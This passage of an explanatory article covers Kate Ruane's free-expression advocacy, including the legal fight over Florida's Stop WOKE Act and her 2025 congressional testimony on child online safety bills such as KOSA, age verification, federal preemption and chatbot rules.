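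Prosecutors can now enforce the act throughout Tennessee. But in *Blount Pride, Inc. v. Desmond*, the ACLU of Tennessee tells performers that drag remains legal because the courts have read the ban narrowly.

### Florida's Stop WOKE Act

PEN America uses the term "educational gag order" for a law or policy that restricts what teachers may teach or discuss in class, for example about race. Between January 2021 and October 2024, PEN America counted 365 such bills in 46 states, and 38 of the bills became law. Florida's Individual Freedom Act of 2022, better known as the Stop WOKE Act, is among the most prominent of these laws. It applied to public schools, public universities and training in private workplaces.

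The act lists eight concepts about race, colour, sex and national origin that instructors may not promote. One is that members of one race are morally superior to members of another, which few professors would want to teach. Others come closer to real academic disputes, such as the idea that merit and colour-blindness are racist, or that people should receive adverse treatment because of their race to achieve diversity. Instructors may criticise all eight or discuss them "in an objective manner without endorsement", so a professor could arguably break the law by defending affirmative action but not by attacking it.

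A university that knowingly failed to correct a violation would lose its performance funding for the next year. The University of South Florida's performance funding was worth about $73 million in 2021–22. A professor who refused to change a lecture could lose their job.

Professors and students sued, and a federal judge blocked the university provisions in November 2022, before Ruane joined PEN America. Florida appealed, and PEN America filed an amicus brief supporting the professors in *Pernell v. Lamb*. The brief described how the University of Central Florida's sociology department had cancelled every course on race. It also described an assistant professor at Florida State who had studied critical race theory and whose department chair suggested she delay seeking tenure because of the law, which she did.

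Ruane publicly defended the brief, calling the act "wholly incompatible with the First Amendment" in a PEN America statement. She may also have worked on the text, since FOSI credits her with helping to draft briefs against educational gag orders, but it does not say which briefs.

In its release, PEN America described the act as a ban on discussing certain topics, but the act allowed neutral discussion of them. The brief's examples suggest that this exception did little to reassure people. A department that cancels a course is choosing not to test the line between objective teaching and endorsement.

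Florida argued that the law prevented discrimination. When the same appeals court struck down the law's section on workplace training in March 2024, the governor's office had similarly objected that employers should not be able to require staff to learn that one race is morally superior, according to Fortune (2024). PEN America had filed a brief in that case as well.

The state's more ambitious argument was that it pays professors, so their lectures are its own speech and it can decide what they contain. Government does not have to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which for professors include lecturing. But the Court expressly left open whether that rule applied to teaching and scholarship.

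On 7 July 2026 the appeals court held 2–1 that *Garcetti* did not apply to Florida's ban. In *Pernell v. Lamb*, Judge Grant (2026) explained that *Garcetti* exists to let public agencies manage their offices, whereas Florida's legislature had banned opinions in advance at every public university in the state. She reasoned that no academic freedom would remain if the rule covered every word of every lecture, and called Florida's claim to own its professors' speech "a breathtaking assertion of power". She also rejected the discrimination argument, because the act restricted speech itself.

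Under the ruling, universities can still choose which courses to offer, discipline individual teachers and insist on competent instruction. In 1991 the same court let the University of Alabama stop a professor from bringing his religious beliefs into physiology classes. Judge Barbara Lagoa relied on such precedents in her dissent. Grant replied that they all concerned a university supervising its own staff, not a legislature silencing a whole profession.

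In Creators Syndicate's *Why an Appeals Court Blocked a Dangerous Censorship Law in Florida's Universities* (2026), ACLU lawyer Leah Watson described the decision as the first by an appeals court against such a law in higher education. She counted 24 states with laws restricting university teaching on race and gender. The decision upheld only a preliminary injunction, and Steptoe's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Injunction Against the Higher Education Provisions* noted that further review, including by the Supreme Court, was still possible.

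The ruling supports what Ruane said about the act as far as universities are concerned. She had also argued that educators in general must be able to discuss topics relevant to their subjects. The court did not decide whether this applies to schoolteachers, whose curriculum the states have traditionally controlled much more closely.

### Book bans, disinformation and departure

Less is on record about the rest of her work. According to her FOSI biography, which names no bills, she "collaborated on legislative efforts to end book bans in schools". Legislation matters here because the Supreme Court's main case on removing books from school libraries, *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), produced no majority opinion on what the First Amendment requires. PEN America's best-known research on the subject, *Banned in the USA* (2022), predates Ruane's time there. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Nadine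 Farid Johnson* lists Johnson, then head of PEN America's Washington office, as a co-author. Johnson also co-wrote PEN America's 2023 report on generative AI and free expression.

Ruane also built a team to reduce the impact of disinformation before the 2024 elections. Of all her work there, this was closest to the job PEN America had announced, but she left for CDT in late 2023, about a year before the vote. Jonathan Friedman, the lead author of many PEN America reports, now holds the Sy Syms post as managing director, according to the documentary festival DC/DOX.

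## Directing the Free Expression Project at CDT

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) works on privacy and free speech online. It lobbies Congress, files lawsuits and amicus briefs, and researches how people use technology. Before she joined, Ruane had often taken the same positions as CDT, including opposing Trump's social media order and the EARN IT Act. Since late 2023 she has directed its Free Expression Project, which covers the law on what people may say and read online.

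By 2025, much of the argument about that law concerned children. In July, Ruane took part in an event on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Texas age verification ruling. Some speakers there warned that reading the decision broadly could endanger free speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Clash on Online Age Verification* (2025). On 2 December, she testified before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee considering 19 child safety bills. Hendrix (2025) published the full exchange in *Transcript*.

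Six of the bills matter most here:

- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to provide safeguards for minors and controls for parents, and to undergo audits. The Senate had a different version.
- COPPA 2.0 would extend the 1998 federal law on children's online privacy to teenagers.
- The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify ages and give parents control over downloads.
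- The RESET Act would bar platforms from keeping accounts for anyone under 16.
- Sammy's Law would make large platforms work with outside software that alerts parents to dangers in their children's accounts.
- The SAFE Bots Act would stop AI chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and make them tell children that they are software.

Ruane was the Democrats' witness, according to The Washington Times (2025). She testified alongside Marc Berkman of the Organization for Social Media Safety, a consumer group, and Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank that had helped develop the ideas behind some of the bills. Paul Lekas represented the Software and Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 members. The audience included parents whose children had died after being bullied or sold drugs through social media.

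She said Congress should pass a general privacy law, respect minors' speech rights, limit the risks of age checks, listen to teenagers and parents, and leave the states free to do more.

### Privacy and the FTC

Ruane traced many online harms to advertising. Platforms collect personal data to sell advertisements, and she argued that they mistake the time people spend on a service for a sign that they value it. A privacy law that protected everyone would change those incentives. Companies also wouldn't need to find out which of their users are children, as they would under most of the other bills.

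None of the 19 bills was such a law. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, admitted that Congress would already have passed one if it were easy. Ruane therefore also supported narrower measures if Congress drafted them well, including COPPA 2.0 and Pallone's bill to stop data brokers from selling minors' data. Lekas objected that the data broker bill had no exemptions and could disrupt useful services such as car insurance for teenage drivers and scouting for college scholarships.

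Most of the bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for enforcement. President Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners in March, and the Supreme Court was due to hear a challenge by one of them six days after the hearing, K-12 Dive reported. Ruane said that laws without good enforcement are "at best just words on the page" and at worst weapons for the powerful. She feared that a partisan FTC would go easy on companies the president liked and use child safety laws against groups it disfavoured, including transgender people and their families.

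Ruane also wanted families to be able to sue. Lekas replied that such suits often punish technical violations that harmed nobody, and that the legal costs fall hardest on small firms. He gave the example of the Illinois biometric privacy law behind the Facebook suit that Ruane had cited at the ACLU. Her case for private suits is stronger if the FTC is unreliable. She also thought the agency's fines were too small, and called a recent $10 million penalty against Disney "a rounding error" for a $200 billion company.

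### Two versions of KOSA

The First Amendment protects minors too. Ruane quoted Justice Scalia's 2011 opinion striking down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. He wrote that government may keep protected material from minors only in "relatively narrow and well-defined circumstances".

The main dispute over KOSA was about its duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against named harms to their users. Ruane thought the Senate's version was too broad. Platforms would have to guess which posts might harm a child, and because the FTC could punish a wrong guess, it would be safer to hide anything controversial. She expected this to affect posts about LGBTQ people, climate change and armed conflicts. She said the House version essentially limited the duty to categories of content that were already illegal, which left platforms less to guess about.

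This put her at odds with several Democrats on the panel. Kathy Castor called the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 "a gift to the big tech companies" and submitted a letter from 408 organisations that wanted the Senate's KOSA. Kim Schrier called the House bill toothless. Another member said that TikTok had sent 13-year-olds more material on self-harm and eating disorders. The critics had a point about the bill's reach, because much material of that kind is lawful and a duty limited to illegal content would not cover it. The bill's rules on addictive design might still reduce how much of it teenagers see. Ruane accepted that gap to protect other lawful speech.

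Lekas, the industry's witness, agreed with her about the Senate bill. He cited a 2024 appeals court ruling that a law requiring platforms to assess the risk of harm to children can unconstitutionally regulate content, even if legislators present it as a rule about design.

Thayer thought Congress had more freedom. He said that in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court had "categorically rejected" the argument that merely regulating an algorithm raises a First Amendment issue. That overstates the decision, because the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, because the government had good reason to worry about China's access to Americans' data. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The case offers some support for laws aimed at data collection,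 but much less for laws aimed at what teenagers see.

Ruane said the House's KOSA was "preferable to flatly banning minors" from social media, which the RESET Act would do for those under 16. The RESET Act's sponsor, Erin Houchin, asked Thayer whether it would survive in court. He said it would, and that an appeals court had upheld a similar Florida law, though at that point the court had only let Florida enforce its law during the appeal.

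### Age assurance

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, such as self-declaration, an identity document or an estimate from a photo of the user's face. A service that uses it to identify children has to check adults too. Ruane warned that hackers could steal the documents and face scans, and that people would avoid sensitive subjects if they had to identify themselves first. She added that some methods work less well for people who are not white and for people with differing gender identities. She cited a forthcoming Georgia Tech study as evidence that the privacy and security risks were already real.

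Lekas shared part of this concern. He said mandatory verification often means collecting government IDs from everyone, and he preferred age estimation and parental controls. CDT had taken a similar position in *The Landscape for Age Verification* (2025), which called the new age checks well-meaning but warned of unintended consequences.

Thayer dismissed the privacy objection as "a farce". He argued that Apple and Google already know how old their users are and could pass an encrypted signal to each app. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who used to develop apps, argued more carefully that a typical phone might have a hundred apps, and that a hundred companies would hold the data if each app checked its user's age, but only one would if the operating system checked once.

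This is a good answer to the danger of data breaches. It does less to address Ruane's other concerns, because a mistaken age estimate could carry over to every app the user opens. Thayer also weakened his case by dwelling on the companies' privacy records. He told the subcommittee that Apple had recorded users' private conversations without their consent, which is a reason not to trust it with a national system of age checks.

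The *Paxton* ruling does not settle whether states may require age checks on social media. As Lekas noted, it concerned sites with sexually explicit material, which states may keep from minors. Most of what teenagers read on social media is lawful for them to see, so an age check there restricts speech that the Texas law did not cover.

Ruane did not ask Congress to reject every age requirement. If it imposed one, she wanted companies to collect as little data as possible, delete it afterwards and be open about how the system worked.

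The same problem arises in COPPA 2.0 over how much a company must know before the law applies to it. Under the House version, most companies would have duties only if they actually knew that a user was a minor, which rewards companies that avoid finding out. The Senate's standard was stricter and covered every company, but that can push companies to check everyone's age to protect themselves. Ruane wanted something in between, which she admitted was "a difficult balance to strike", but she did not propose wording.

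### What teenagers and parents told CDT

CDT had asked a sample of teenagers and parents about features of the proposed laws. Both groups had safety and privacy concerns about age checks and preferred to let parents declare a child's age. Teenagers liked algorithmic feeds because they felt in control of them. They also wanted more say over who could message them.

These answers help in judging whether families would use a tool, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a teenager can feel in control of a feed and still spend far too long on it. Berkman cited a survey of more than 16,000 teenagers, carried out with UCLA, in which half reported spending over five hours a day on social media.

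Ruane used the research to oppose language in COPPA 2.0 that might let parents delete what their teenagers had posted. Parents had told CDT that this power would be a burden, and teenagers had called it invasive. She praised the House's KOSA because it did not require platforms to show parents the contents of their children's messages. She and Pallone pointed out that some children live with parents who neglect or abuse them.

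Berkman's priority was Sammy's Law, a bill named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died after taking a fentanyl-laced pill he had bought from a dealer on Snapchat. Berkman said the monitoring software covered by the bill would alert parents only to a fixed list of dangers and would be more private than existing arrangements. Ruane's concern about parents' access to communications is relevant to the bill, though she did not discuss it by name. Alerts show parents less than full access would, but the software still has to scan a child's messages to find the dangerous ones.

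She disagreed more directly with Neal Dunn, a Republican whose bill would ban disappearing messages for users under 17. Dunn argued that these messages let predators and drug dealers destroy evidence. Ruane conceded the risk but said the feature also makes it harder for someone to save an intimate message and spread it later, and can protect young people living with domestic violence. People do use the feature in both ways, but neither Dunn nor Ruane offered figures on which is more common.

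### The Texas example

Ruane called the preemption of state law the biggest gap in the package. Many of the bills would have overridden any state law that "relates to" their provisions. StateScoop reported her warning under the headline *Federal preemption could disrupt states' child safety protections, expert warns*.

She used Texas to explain the danger. By her account, its privacy law treats all children's data as sensitive and protects it more strictly than the current federal children's privacy law does. If Congress passed a new law on children's data with the "relates to" wording, a company accused of breaking the Texas rule could reply that the rule also concerns children's data, so it relates to the federal law and no longer applies, even though it is stricter. The state's privacy law would still protect adults, while children would have only the weaker federal rule.

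Ruane preferred conflict preemption, which displaces a state law only if it conflicts with the federal one, for example because a company cannot obey both. A company can usually obey both a strict rule and a lenient one by following the strict one, so the Texas protection would probably remain in force.

Her fear had some basis in earlier cases. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read similar words in a federal airline law broadly enough to stop states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. It later read "relate to" more narrowly in a law on employee benefits, so the words do not always have such a broad effect. But Ruane also had general state laws in mind, including those on deceptive business practices and injury claims. Families might have to spend years in court to learn whether they could still use them.

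Thayer, who disagreed with her about much else, said he agreed "a lot" with her on this and also preferred conflict preemption. Berkman would not take a general position and wanted to judge each bill separately. Lekas wanted a strong national standard that overrode state law, because differing state rules confuse companies and consumers. Obernolte asked why states should be free to upset a balance Congress had struck, and said two people starting a company in a garage could not follow 50 sets of rules.

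Ruane's position also contains a tension. Several states have passed laws that require age verification, parental consent or curfews for minors. A federal law that lets states go further also allows those laws, including ones that burden speech in ways she opposes. She would have to rely on the courts to strike them down.

### Chatbots and state AI laws

Ruane extended her argument about preemption to artificial intelligence. Press reports suggested that Congress might combine the child safety bills with a provision overriding state AI laws. She called this "ill-advised" unless Congress first created strong federal protections at least as broad as the state laws it displaced. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

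Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, asked about her state's new ban on using AI for direct therapy, such as writing treatment plans. Ruane answered that broad preemption would stop states from working out such rules while federal rules were still incomplete. She said the states were "light years ahead" of the federal government on chatbots.

She proposed that companies not let chatbots present themselves as mental health professionals without a licence, which the SAFE Bots Act would also forbid. Such a rule restricts little speech, because it targets a false credential and leaves a chatbot free to discuss depression. She was more worried about data, calling generative AI services "data vacuums" that gather information from users, data brokers and the rest of the internet. She also noted that children tell chatbots very private things. Disclosure rules like those in the SAFE Bots Act would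 not stop companies from keeping that information.

Deepfakes came up only briefly, when Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, asked about "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Boys in her state had used them on pictures of 12-year-old classmates. Ruane first asked what the question covered, then said no one should profit from such apps. She did not say what legal rule should apply to the app stores that sell them.

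### From the hearing to the Senate

The subcommittee approved 18 bills on 11 December, including KOSA and COPPA 2.0 (Hendrix, 2025). Pallone (2025) opposed both because their preemption language would "forever close the door" on stronger state protection. Castor (2026) made the same objection when the full committee took up nine bills on 5 March 2026. By then the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, was promoting a package described in *Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Initiative* (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2026). The package became the KIDS Act, H.R. 7757.

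In June, House leaders announced a bipartisan agreement that included provisions on privacy and data brokers. The revisions were meant to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). These were also two of Ruane's main concerns, but Democrats on the committee had been pressing them for months, so it is hard to say what her testimony added.

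The pairing of KOSA with AI policy that she had warned about also came up again. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, the campaign group Fight for the Future said in June that Meta had dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports that the White House was combining the bill with preemption of state AI laws.

The House passed the KIDS Act at the end of June by 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators considered essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed it. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, McKinney (2026) called it a disjointed package intended to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging.

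The Senate Commerce Committee then unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the committee advanced four bills in all, covering addictive design and AI chatbots among other things, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

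CDT had written to the committee the day before the vote. Its letter, summarised in CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*, praised the attention to children's safety but again asked for a general privacy law. According to Common Dreams, CDT also warned that proposals encouraging age verification or restricting lawful content could undermine privacy and constitutional rights. These are CDT's positions as an organisation, though they match what Ruane had told the House.

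Lawmakers had not agreed on a compromise by 9 October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Houchin hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any deal after the November elections.
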